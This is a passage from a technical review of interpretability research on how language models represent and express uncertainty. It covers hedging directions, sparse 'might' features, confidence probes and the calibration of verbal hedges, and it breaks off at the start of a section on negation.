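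It is less clear that the direction represents hedging specifically. In the experiments on correcting wrong answers, the "uncertain" questions were those with an average verbal uncertainty of at least 0.9. In the judge's examples, an answer with two hedges scores 0.4, so most of the answers to these questions were probably refusals. The direction may therefore mainly separate questions that the model declines to answer from questions that it answers without hedging.

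Hedges may lie partway along a direction that ends in refusal. In one example that fits this reading, the model was asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East, and without steering it correctly named the Harlem. With weak steering, it said it was uncertain about the third river but still named the Harlem. With steering ten times as strong, it said it could not verify the name. A version of the direction built only from hedged and unhedged answers, without refusals, would show whether hedging has a direction of its own.

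### Detecting and softening wrong answers

Ji and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it does not match the reference answer and is not a refusal. They trained a logistic regression to detect hallucinations from verbal and semantic uncertainty together. They measured its performance with AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen response that isn't one. A detector that guesses at random has an expected AUROC of 50%.

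Adding verbal uncertainty to semantic uncertainty improved the AUROC for every model on every question set, though sometimes only slightly. For Llama on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 79.2% to 79.7%, while accuracy fell from 81.1% to 80.8%. The largest gain was for Qwen on PopQA, from 53.4% to 75.4%, but verbal uncertainty alone reached 75.7%. Qwen refused 37% of those questions. Refusals never count as hallucinations and have very high verbal uncertainty, so much of the detector's accuracy may come from recognising refusals.

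Sampling ten answers is slow, so the team also trained linear probes to predict both kinds of uncertainty from the last token of the question. These predictions let the detector flag a risky question before the model starts to answer. For Llama, using them lowered the AUROC from 79.7% to 73.5% on TriviaQA and from 66.0% to 57.2% on NQ-Open, but only from 75.7% to 74.8% on PopQA.

The second application uses steering to make a model's wording match its semantic uncertainty. When the detector flags an answer, the method adds the verbal uncertainty direction with a strength of

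α = clip(SE / ln N − VU, 0, α_max),

where SE is the semantic entropy, N is the number of samples, and the clip keeps α between zero and a maximum chosen for each model. An answer that is flat in wording but varies a lot between samples gets a strong push towards doubt. An answer that is already doubtful enough gets none. The table shows the results as percentages, averaged over the three question sets, before and after steering. It includes a fourth, larger model that the team added for this experiment.

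| Model | Confident wrong answers | All wrong answers | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, confident wrong answers fell by 10.1 percentage points. About two-thirds of that drop (6.7 points) came from a fall in wrong answers of any kind, while refusals rose by 8.8 points. The other 3.4 points were wrong answers that the model still gave but now hedged. In Qwen, hedges accounted for most of the drop (8.5 of 13.5 points). A user might prefer either outcome to a confident error, but the overall drop combines the two.

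Steering also removed some correct answers, in part because semantic entropy can overestimate doubt. When Llama named the winner of the 2013 Grand National, the horse was the same across samples, Auroras Encore, but the jockey and the winning time varied. The entropy was 1.83, and after steering the model said it could not provide the winner. Longer answers contain more such side details, and the team tested only short ones.

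A control experiment on Llama-3.1-8B replaced the direction with random vectors of similar size. On TriviaQA, confident wrong answers fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with random vectors and to 19.0% with the real direction, so random vectors produced about three-quarters of the reduction. The gap was much larger on NQ-Open, where the rate was 40.2% without steering, 35.2% with random vectors and 26.2% with the real direction. Results on PopQA were similar to those on NQ-Open. The direction therefore passes the intervention test on NQ-Open and PopQA, but its effect on TriviaQA is small. It passes the transfer test for short factual questions, which are a narrow range of text.

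### How a small model chooses between "is" and "might"

Mazzaccara and colleagues studied doubt that comes from evidence in the prompt, using 450 short stories from Li and colleagues' tests of modal words. In one story, a stamp is hidden in one of three cases. The right word is "is" if the story rules out two cases and "might" if it rules out only one. The story contains no hedge to copy, so the model has to infer whether one is needed.

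Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, was tested on the stories with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. It could express doubt in three ways: in words, by choosing an "I don't know" option, or with a confidence score from 1 to 5, where anything below 5 counted as uncertain. On the 150 stories with a definite answer, the model consistently expressed certainty. On the 300 stories without one, it wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases in words, 27% with the "I don't know" option and 80% with the score.

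The 14% leaves out 61 responses that listed the candidates or repeated the story's constraints. Counting these would not make the model look more overconfident, because the lists came after an expression of uncertainty and the repetitions made no claim about the answer. The mistakes were concentrated in two story templates, which is more of a concern because the rate could be quite different with other stories.

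When the model was right to be certain, it always wrote a plain assertion rather than using "must". Mazzaccara and colleagues suggest that overconfidence also explains why the models in Li and colleagues' tests did better on necessity than on possibility, since a model that tends to express certainty will do well whenever certainty is correct.

To find what drives the choice of word, they examined transcoder features in layers 20 to 29 on stories the model had answered correctly, and gave each feature two scores.

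The selectivity score is Cohen's *d*, the difference between a feature's average activations on the two kinds of story divided by the typical spread of the values. Features with *d* above 0.2 counted as certainty-specific, those below −0.2 as uncertainty-specific, and the rest as shared. The causal score measures how strongly a feature pushes the next word towards "is" or "did" and away from "might" or "could", either directly or through later features. The team calculated it for the 500 most selective features and averaged each feature's ranks on the two scores. They excluded any feature that was more active in one kind of story but pushed towards the wrong word for it.

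Both scores are necessary because a feature can respond to a solved puzzle without affecting the next word. In both kinds of story, most of the activity came from shared features. A broad mix of these shared features also promoted "is", while certainty-specific features contributed almost nothing to it. Uncertainty-specific features supplied most of the push towards "might" and "could", and 15 of them accounted for half of the direct push. Their labels in a public feature database include "possibility" and "variations of could".

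Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model defaults to certainty and that uncertainty is a "sparse override", meaning that a small group of features has to become active enough to displace "is". The model's mistakes fit this account. In stories where it was wrongly certain, only 43.5% of the 2,302 uncertainty-specific features were active, at about two-thirds of their usual strength. In responses that listed the candidates, 63% were active, at slightly above their usual strength.

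To test this account directly, the team took 34 stories that the model had got wrong and multiplied the activations of the top 20 uncertainty features. Multiplying by 1.5 corrected 23 of the answers, and by 2.5 or more corrected 32. They then suppressed the same features in 206 stories where the model had correctly hedged. Halving the activations left 39% of the answers correct, and setting them to zero left none. Suppressing random features had almost no effect. Suppressing the top 20 certainty features in the stories with a definite answer changed nothing.

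The suppression test is strong evidence that Qwen3-4B needs these features to hedge in these stories. The boost test is weaker evidence, because the team had selected the features partly because they push the model towards "might" and "could", and tested the boost only on stories they already knew the model had got wrong. The same boost might turn a justified "is" into "might", although multiplying an inactive feature leaves it at zero, which would limit such errors.

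The claim that certainty is the default has weaker support. The team started each answer with "The stamp", and "is" often follows such a phrase in any text, so part of the default could be ordinary grammar. Testing an opening that is more often followed by a hedge would help. Removing 20 certainty features had no effect, possibly because many other features have the same function. One feature does seem specific to certainty. It responds to the word "is" in the story's constraints, and it was active in 98% of the certain stories but only 40% of the uncertain ones.

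### From "might" to "I don't know", and to numbers

If the twenty features represent doubt in general, boosting them should also help when the model expresses doubt in other ways. This held only in part when the model had an "I don't know" option. Tripling the features corrected 30 of 82 overconfident answers and raised accuracy from 72.7% to 82.7%. "I don't know" contains neither "might" nor "could", so the features do more than promote particular words. But the other 52 errors remained, even though this boost was slightly stronger than the one that corrected nearly all the errors when the model hedged in words.

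Boosting the features also helped in other languages. In translated versions of the stories, it raised accuracy on the uncertain ones from 43.9% to 57.2% in Italian and from 64.1% to 70.6% in Chinese. Mazzaccara and colleagues take this as evidence of an abstract uncertainty signal that arises before the model chooses words in a particular language. That is plausible, but the boost corrected only about a quarter of the Italian errors and less than a fifth of the Chinese ones.

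When the model gave its confidence as a number, the boost corrected only 1 of 241 errors. The model was already assigning the score "5" a probability of 95% on average in these cases, and the boost lowered the expected score only slightly. The numeric score may depend on other features. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports directions that change a model's numeric ratings of answers that contain no hedge words. Numeric ratings and hedging can still affect each other, since *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that steering along a direction for reported confidence changed how often Gemma 4 declined to answer.

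The last transfer test used questions about probable and improbable events from Lepori and colleagues' work on modal difference vectors. Mazzaccara and colleagues set the features to the levels they had reached in the stories, or to multiples of those levels, instead of multiplying their existing activity. A language model rated the resulting answers to both kinds of question as less certain. The effect grew with stronger settings only for improbable events.

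Some of these changes are hard to interpret as added doubt. In one answer, "someone can start a fire" became "someone could start a fire". The question began with "Could someone", and in this context both words can describe the event without hedging the claim. In another answer, about chopping a carrot with a sword, "certainly possible" became a description of the scenario as unusual and impractical, which is a comment on the event. The features might therefore represent possibility in a broader sense than epistemic modality.

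### Unfamiliar names and the opposite default

The stories contain everything the model needs to answer, but for a factual question about a person or a film, the model has to recall the answer from training. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for internal signs of whether a model can do this. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

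They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active at the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the other way round. To find features that worked across all four types of name, they scored each feature by its worst result on any type. In Gemma 2 2B, the best "unknown" feature was active for altered names such as "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The correct versions activated the best "known" feature. The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers.

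Steering the features changed how often the model refused to answer. When the team strengthened the "unknown" feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it could also refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, although it did make the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The team also altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals became much rarer. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The steering vectors were very large, about twice as long as the activations they changed.

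Part of the mechanism involves attention heads in later layers that copy facts about a name to the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even when the name was known. The feature may therefore make it harder for the model to recall the fact, as well as making a refusal more likely. The same features had only a slight effect when the model was asked whether it was sure it knew the name. Without steering, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

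In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave the model a bare sentence to complete about which sport Michael Batkin plays, it guessed pickleball. When they asked it as an assistant, it apologised and said that it could find no record of him. The assistant conversation format activates a group of "can't answer" features whatever the question is, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the group, and the model answers "Basketball".

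When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. The other interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers say they found only part of the mechanism.

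The same circuit may explain one confident error, in which the model credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. Weakening the known-answer features enough made the model refuse to answer. A training experiment in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) points to a similar problem. Models learned to refuse questions that led to one type of hallucination, but they refused only 28% of those that led to another type, where the internal states were more specific to the subject.

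Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen3-4B have opposite defaults. Haiku refuses unless known-answer features are active, while Qwen writes "is" unless uncertainty features are active. The models, their training and the tasks all differ, and the point at which the researchers looked may also matter. Lindsey and colleagues examined the first word of the reply, where the model can still apologise. Mazzaccara and colleagues had already written "The stamp" for the model, which committed it to a sentence about the stamp. The same model could have both defaults, so that it declines to answer at the start of a reply but states a claim without hedging once it has begun one.

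There is some evidence that Qwen3-4B does not decline by default, at least for these stories. With the "I don't know" option, the model could decline from its first word, but it was overconfident more often than when it answered in words. However, the stories have no unfamiliar names and give the model plenty of information, so questions about invented people would be a better test.

A model can also represent that it lacks knowledge without expressing doubt. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction perfectly separated questions about made-up places from questions about real ones, but it made refusals less likely. Conversely, a model can express ignorance of something it knows. In another case from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, asking a model to play a preschool child strengthened an "I don't know" feature for a question it normally answers correctly.

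Ferrando and colleagues also examined the chat model Gemma 2B just before it began its answer, looking for features that were more active when the answer would be wrong. The best one predicted errors with an AUROC of 73.2%. In ordinary text, it was most active on statements such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". The same feature thus responded both to missing information in a text and to questions the model was about to get wrong. If such overlap is common, a detector trained on a model's own uncertainty could fire on a cautious source even when the model summarizes it accurately.

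### One direction or twenty features

Mazzaccara and colleagues say that their results confirm the linear dimension of uncertainty that Ji and colleagues found. Mathematically, the two descriptions are compatible. Each transcoder feature *i* has an activation *aᵢ* and a vector *dᵢ* that it adds to the residual stream. Multiplying a set of activations by *m* therefore adds

(m − 1) Σ aᵢ dᵢ

to the stream. This sum is a single vector, so boosting twenty features at one token also pushes the activations in a single direction. The difference is that Ji and colleagues' direction is the same for every question, whereas this vector depends on which features are active and how strongly.

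The method that Ji and colleagues used also cannot determine how many mechanisms a model has for doubt, because subtracting one average from another always gives exactly one direction. Their steering results show that this direction is enough to change how much doubt a model expresses, but not that every hedge depends on it.

We might expect the direction and the features to overlap somewhat, because both operate in the middle to late layers and affect refusals as well as hedges. But the evidence comes from different models, tokens and sources of doubt. Ji and colleagues took their direction from the end of a factual question, before the model tried to answer. The twenty features come from stories in which the doubt follows from the premises, and were selected for their effect on the word after "The stamp". The direction and the features could share a late stage that produces doubtful wording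 while depending on different earlier signals.

Other work suggests that models separate several kinds of doubt. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) studied three larger models with 24 to 31 billion parameters. They compared activations on pairs of prompts that differed in ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence or general uncertainty, though the prompts never named these properties. The difference in activations for ambiguity promoted words such as "ambiguous", while the one for conflicting evidence promoted "controversial" and the one for missing information promoted "unable". They then built four steering directions from vocabulary lists and made them perpendicular to each other. In their examples, each direction made the model hesitate. Because the researchers imposed the separation between these directions, the different words promoted by the activation differences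 are better evidence that the model separates the categories.

Some of these directions can also create unwarranted doubt. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), a model correctly treated the question "When was the current Dalai Lama born?" as clear until the researchers added an ambiguity vector. It then called the phrasing slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title. *The Value Axis* (2026) suggests that earlier uncertainty directions, including Ji and colleagues', could be part of a more general signal of whether the model is on the right track.

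The single direction and the twenty features probably overlap without being identical, and a fairly simple experiment could check this. Researchers could compute Ji and colleagues' direction in Qwen3-4B, compare it with the twenty features' output vectors, and then steer the model along the direction while holding those features at zero. If steering no longer increased hedging, the direction's effect would depend on the features, while a continued increase would mean that Qwen3-4B has another way to produce hedged wording.

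## Whether expressed confidence follows the model's internal signal of accuracy

Steering can make a model sound more or less certain, but this helps a reader only if the certainty matches how often the model is right. Four studies from 2026 compared models' internal signals of how likely an answer is to be correct with their internal signals of how confident they are or will claim to be. The studies mostly used numeric scores or fixed labels such as "almost certain", which are easier to measure than free wording. Their results may not apply to hedges, since boosting the features that made Qwen3-4B write "might" barely changed its numeric scores.

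### How a model arrives at a confidence score

Suppose a model answers a trivia question and is then asked how confident it is. It could work out a rating at that point by looking back at the question and answer, or it could retrieve an evaluation it made while writing the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* tested these two possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The experiments focused on two tokens, the line break just after the answer and the colon after which the model writes its rating. What the model computes at the line break can't depend on the request for a rating, because the request comes later in the text.

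Steering at either the line break or the colon changed the rating. The effect peaked in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

For the patching test, the team replaced the activations at the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which removed the information about what the model had answered. Its confidence ratings fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activation at the line break, at layer 25, brought back part of the original rating. Restoring it at the colon brought back nearly all of it in late layers, as expected, because the model produces the rating directly from that position. The team also copied the line-break activation from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The rating dropped more than when both questions had high ratings, so the activation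 carries confidence as well as the content of the answer.

To trace the route, they blocked attention between pairs of positions, using a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Colon to question and answer | about 10%, the same as a control | none |
| Line break to answer | about 20% | 22–28 |
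| Colon to line break | about 21% | 30–36 |

This is consistent with the model gathering confidence information from the answer, storing it at the line break and retrieving it at the colon. But even the most disruptive block left about four-fifths of the ratings intact. With a longer prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break had no effect, possibly because the information also passed through the hundred or so tokens between them. The line break is probably an important store, but not the only one.

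The stored signal contains more than the probabilities the model assigned to its answer tokens. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%. The team concludes that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. That is plausible, but these percentages measure how well the ratings can be predicted, not whether the answers are right. The average token probability separated right from wrong answers slightly better than the ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71.

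### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained separate probes for accuracy and stated confidence in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times, using prompts that didn't mention confidence, and trained a linear probe on the last token of the prompt to predict the share of correct answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between its predictions and the model's accuracy was 0.80. They trained a second probe to predict the model's confidence ratings, using prompts that asked only for a rating from 0 to 100 and told the model not to solve the problem. On new questions, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the confidence probe explained up to 85% of the variation in ratings.

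The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

A toy model shows how a hedge could fail to follow the internal signal of accuracy. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (*a*, *c*). The accuracy direction is (1, 0), so a probe along it reads *a*. The confidence direction is (0, 1), and the wording depends only on *c*. The model writes "certainly" if *c* is above 2, "probably" if it is between 1 and 2, and "possibly" if it is lower. On one question, the activation is (0.6, 3) and the model is right in 60 of 100 attempts, so *a* matches its accuracy exactly. But the model writes "certainly" because *c* is 3. It also writes "certainly" on an easier question with the activation (0.9, 3). Steering the first activation by (0, −1.5) changes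 the word to "probably" and leaves the accuracy reading at 0.6.

Even if the confidence and accuracy directions are nearly perpendicular, *c* could still rise with *a* from one question to the next, and the model would then say "certainly" mostly when it was right. A cosine near zero is also weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Miao and Ungar therefore repeated the comparison with ten directions for each property. The ten accuracy directions explained at most 5.6% of the variation in stated confidence, and removing them left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explanatory power.

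The size of the separation depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar used differences in means instead of probes, the cosine between the two directions rose to 0.26 at layer 21 for prompts that asked only for a rating. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a worked solution, it fell to −0.63 at layer 15, so the directions were partly opposed. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest the model treats effort on hard problems as a sign of competence.

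The name is misleading. The prompt asked for the rating first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the reversal must come from the request itself. Reasoning before answering can help. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, found that both GPT-5's hedges and its numeric scores became more reliable when it first reasoned for about 1,000 tokens. In other cases, reasoning may make little difference to confidence. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, made a forecasting model answer before it had reasoned, and recovered most of its eventual answers and its confidence in them.

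### Steering the score towards the accuracy signal

To build a steering vector for stated confidence, Miao and Ungar asked each question with up to eleven instructions, some of which told the model to be very unsure of its abilities. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for confidence ratings below 25 from the average for ratings above 75. On maths problems, Mistral-7B's average rating was 65 without steering, 23 with strong negative steering and 99 with strong positive steering. The vector from maths problems also shifted ratings on other subjects, although it moved Qwen's by only a few points.

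Raising or lowering every score does not make the scores more informative. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 30 models on 10 tasks and found that prompts encouraging a confident attitude raised stated confidence without tying it more closely to the models' internal probabilities. Miao and Ungar therefore choose a separate steering strength for each question. The accuracy probe first estimates the model's chance of answering question *q* correctly, *p_q*. On a separate set of questions, they measure *g*(*α*), the average rating that the model gives at steering strength *α*. They then set

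α_q = g⁻¹(p_q).

If the probe predicts 60% accuracy and ratings average 60 at a strength of −0.3, the method uses −0.3 for that question.

Expected calibration error measures the result by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between that confidence and accuracy. The table shows this error on maths problems, in percentage points. SteerConf is an earlier method that combines ratings from cautious and confident prompts.

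| Model | Without steering | SteerConf | Adaptive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 |

These improvements are large, but the information about accuracy comes from the probe, and steering only makes the model repeat it. Reporting the probe's estimate directly might work just as well, and the comparison doesn't test this. The method also needs a separate pass in which the model only rates its confidence, and each final score is an average of 50 ratings. Fine-tuning the model's stated confidence to match a probe's estimate could avoid this extra computation.

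### Readiness to commit to an answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* questions whether stated confidence is mainly an estimate of accuracy. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a later prompt, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The earlier prompts did not mention this choice.

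The ratings predicted the choice better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC higher by 0.16 on average across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. For the probabilities that models assigned to the answers, the average difference was close to zero.

Ratings could predict a model's choice to give or withhold an answer better than they predict correctness, even if they were pure estimates of accuracy. If a model withholds every answer rated below some cut-off, the ratings will predict its choices perfectly, however poorly they predict correctness. The study therefore removed the part of each rating that the answer probabilities could predict. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

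This is evidence for a separate signal of readiness to commit, but a shared mistake would produce the same pattern. If a model misjudges an answer once, stores the result and uses it for both the rating and the later choice, the error will predict the choice but not whether the answer is correct. The storage at the line break makes this explanation realistic.

Probes on Gemma 4 31B showed a similar separation between the model's choice and the correctness of its answer. Just after the answer, before the model had seen the options, one probe predicted which it would choose with an AUROC of 0.94. Another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.66, and the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was −0.01. At the last token of the question, before the model had answered, the best AUROCs were 0.68 for the choice and 0.53 for correctness. Most of the signal for the choice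 therefore appears only once the model has an answer to evaluate.

### Features for uncertainty and for error

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for sparse features that track uncertainty separately from error. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities over four answer options, rather than asking for ratings. They looked for features that were more active when the model was uncertain than when it was confident, among correct answers, and for features that were more active when it was wrong than when it was right, among confident answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, 700 features passed only the uncertainty comparison, 255 passed only the error comparison and 102 passed both.

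Suppressing a single uncertainty feature could lower accuracy by as much as 10 percentage points. Of the 137 error features tested, 68% had almost no effect on accuracy. The model may not use these features, but some could also be chance findings. The study used a very large number of statistical tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and only 7.5% of the error features were still classified as error features when the boundary between "confident" and "uncertain" was moved.

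Suppressing 55 of the features that passed both comparisons raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205. The model probably became much more overconfident, though Patel and colleagues treat the result as an improvement. An entropy of 0.2 (using natural logarithms) is about what a model gets by putting 95% of its probability on one option, and this model was still wrong 37% of the time.

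The same group of features is more useful for deciding when to answer. Three of them predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 for output entropy. When the model answered only if these features indicated at least a 60% chance of being right, it answered 53% of the questions with 81% accuracy. When it could choose "I don't know" instead, it answered 91% with 64% accuracy. A looser cut-off on the features, which let through 90% of the questions, gave 66% accuracy, so most of their advantage came from declining more often.

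### Why the studies reach different conclusions

All four studies found that confidence and correctness are at least partly separate inside the model, but they measured different things.

| Study | Measure of confidence | Measure of accuracy | Evidence of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* | Rating of an answer already given | Whether that answer is right | Answer probabilities explain 10% of the variation in ratings |
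| Miao and Ungar | Rating without solving the problem | Share of 50 attempts that are right | Cosine below 0.04 |
| *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* | Rating, and later choice to give or withhold the answer | Whether that answer is right | Cosine of −0.01 between choice and correctness |
| Patel and colleagues | Entropy over four options | Whether the top option is right | 102 of 1,057 features respond to both |

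The studies disagree most about how much a model encodes about its own accuracy. Miao and Ungar argue that the information is present but that the model's expressed confidence doesn't reflect it. In Gemma 4, however, the correctness probe did about as well as the model's ratings and answer probabilities combined, so it found little information that those outputs didn't already provide. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Miao and Ungar's probe estimates how hard a question is for the model, whereas the Gemma probe estimates whether a particular answer to a factual multiple-choice question is correct.

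A question's wording can also show how difficult it is. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers to a question would disagree. In 12 of 24 cases, a simple classifier using only the question's words did at least as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe worked. Probes at later layers usually did better than the word classifier. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe needs the same comparison, because the topic of a maths problem may reveal a lot about its difficulty.

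Sarfati and colleagues found that their probes gave better-calibrated estimates than the confidence three models stated in their forecasts, which provides some support for the view that models fail to express what they encode. But the probes were trained on which forecasts turned out to be right, so they could learn to correct overconfidence directly.

The two studies of Gemma also interpret the stored signal differently, one as an evaluation of the answer and the other as readiness to commit to it. Both could be right, because an activation that contains both would predict ratings better than answer probabilities do. Miao and Ungar's ratings may depend on a different mechanism, because their models had no answer to evaluate when they gave the rating. Steering Gemma 3 at the last token before the answer did not affect its later rating.

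The similarity between the steering vectors for stated confidence and answer probability also depends on the model. Their cosine was 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers of Gemma 4, but reached about 0.80 in Gemma 3. In smaller models, confidence ratings may be unrelated to whether the model chooses to answer or pass. Ghosh and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.07) between numeric scores and this choice in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models gave scores of at least 90 in 87% of their responses, but passed on 27% of those questions.

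### Whether hedge phrases have stable meanings

Words like "probably" have no exact numerical meaning, so researchers need a way to turn them into numbers. Tao and colleagues collected people's ratings of hedged answers, trained a small model to predict them, and used it to score answers to SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the wording barely separated right from wrong answers in most models. Telling a model to hedge when it was uncertain often improved the separation. The AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.70 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.62 to 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 0.50 to 0.53 for GPT-5. Many models can therefore express more about their accuracy than they do by default.

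These scores assume that a model means the same thing by a phrase as people do. A model could instead use "perhaps" whenever it is 90% confident, which would confuse readers but still be consistent. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this kind of consistency in 13 models on 11 question sets. They define a phrase's marker internal confidence as the model's average confidence in the sentences that contain it:

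MIC(E) = (1/S) Σ conf(s),

where *S* is the number of sentences *s* with the phrase *E*. Confidence in a sentence, conf(*s*), comes from repeated sampling, much as in Yona and colleagues' study. If a model writes "probably" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the phrase has a value of 0.7.

Within one question set, these values were fairly stable. The average gap between a phrase's value and the model's confidence in a new sentence containing it was 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the values came from a different question set, the gap was 0.12 to 0.29. Part of this change reflects how difficult the questions were, because in several models a phrase had a lower value on question sets where the model was less accurate. Different phrases also had similar values, even though the models' confidence in individual sentences varied widely.

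The order of the phrases seemed more stable than their values, mostly because of the difference between hedging and not hedging rather than differences between hedges. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between question sets was 0.88 when "no hedge" counted as one of the phrases, but 0.27 when it was excluded. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, excluding it lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.39. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, showed no such drop. Liu and Cohan measured confidence only from sampled answers, so activations could still contain finer distinctions than the words express.

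Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared models' use of phrases with people's readings. They combined earlier psychological studies into a table of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 human ratings for each. They then gave every phrase a second value, chosen to predict whether a model's answers were correct. If *c* is the average value of the phrases in an answer, and *z* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the method minimises the average of

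−z log c − (1 − z) log(1 − c),

plus a term that pulls similarly spelled phrases towards each other. Without that term, and with one phrase per answer, the best value for a phrase is simply the share of answers containing it that are correct. The values thus describe how reliable the answers are, not what the activations encode.

The table shows some of the values for GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science questions.

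| Phrase | People's average reading | Fitted value for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

Taken literally, the values mean that an answer with "I think" is about twice as likely to be right as one with "very likely". GPT-4o might use "very likely" mainly on questions that are hard for it, but the individual values don't look precise. "Can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" all have exactly the same value, and the values imply that answers with "likely" are never right, which is hard to believe. The method used only 300 questions per set to learn the values, so there may have been very few examples of some phrases.

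The evidence for the general mismatch is stronger. On a set of school maths problems, people's readings of GPT-4o's phrases predicted correctness worse than chance (AUROC 0.41), while the fitted values reached about 0.6. On SciQ, values fitted to one model also predicted correctness for others (AUROC 0.60 to 0.72), so different models seem to use these phrases in somewhat similar ways.

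## How models compute negation

Dropping the "not" from "the drug did not reduce pain" in a summary reverses the study's finding. Language models have had trouble with this word for years. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested BERT, an early model that fills in missing words, on simple sentences about categories. BERT gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree" after both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a". Across the test, it gave the higher probability to the word that made the sentence true in every affirmative sentence, and to the word that made it false in every negative one.

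In 2026, four teams searched left-to-right models for the negation computation that BERT seemed to lack. They found internal responses to "not" even when the model answered incorrectly, but they describe the mechanism differently.

### Why "not" needs more than word associations

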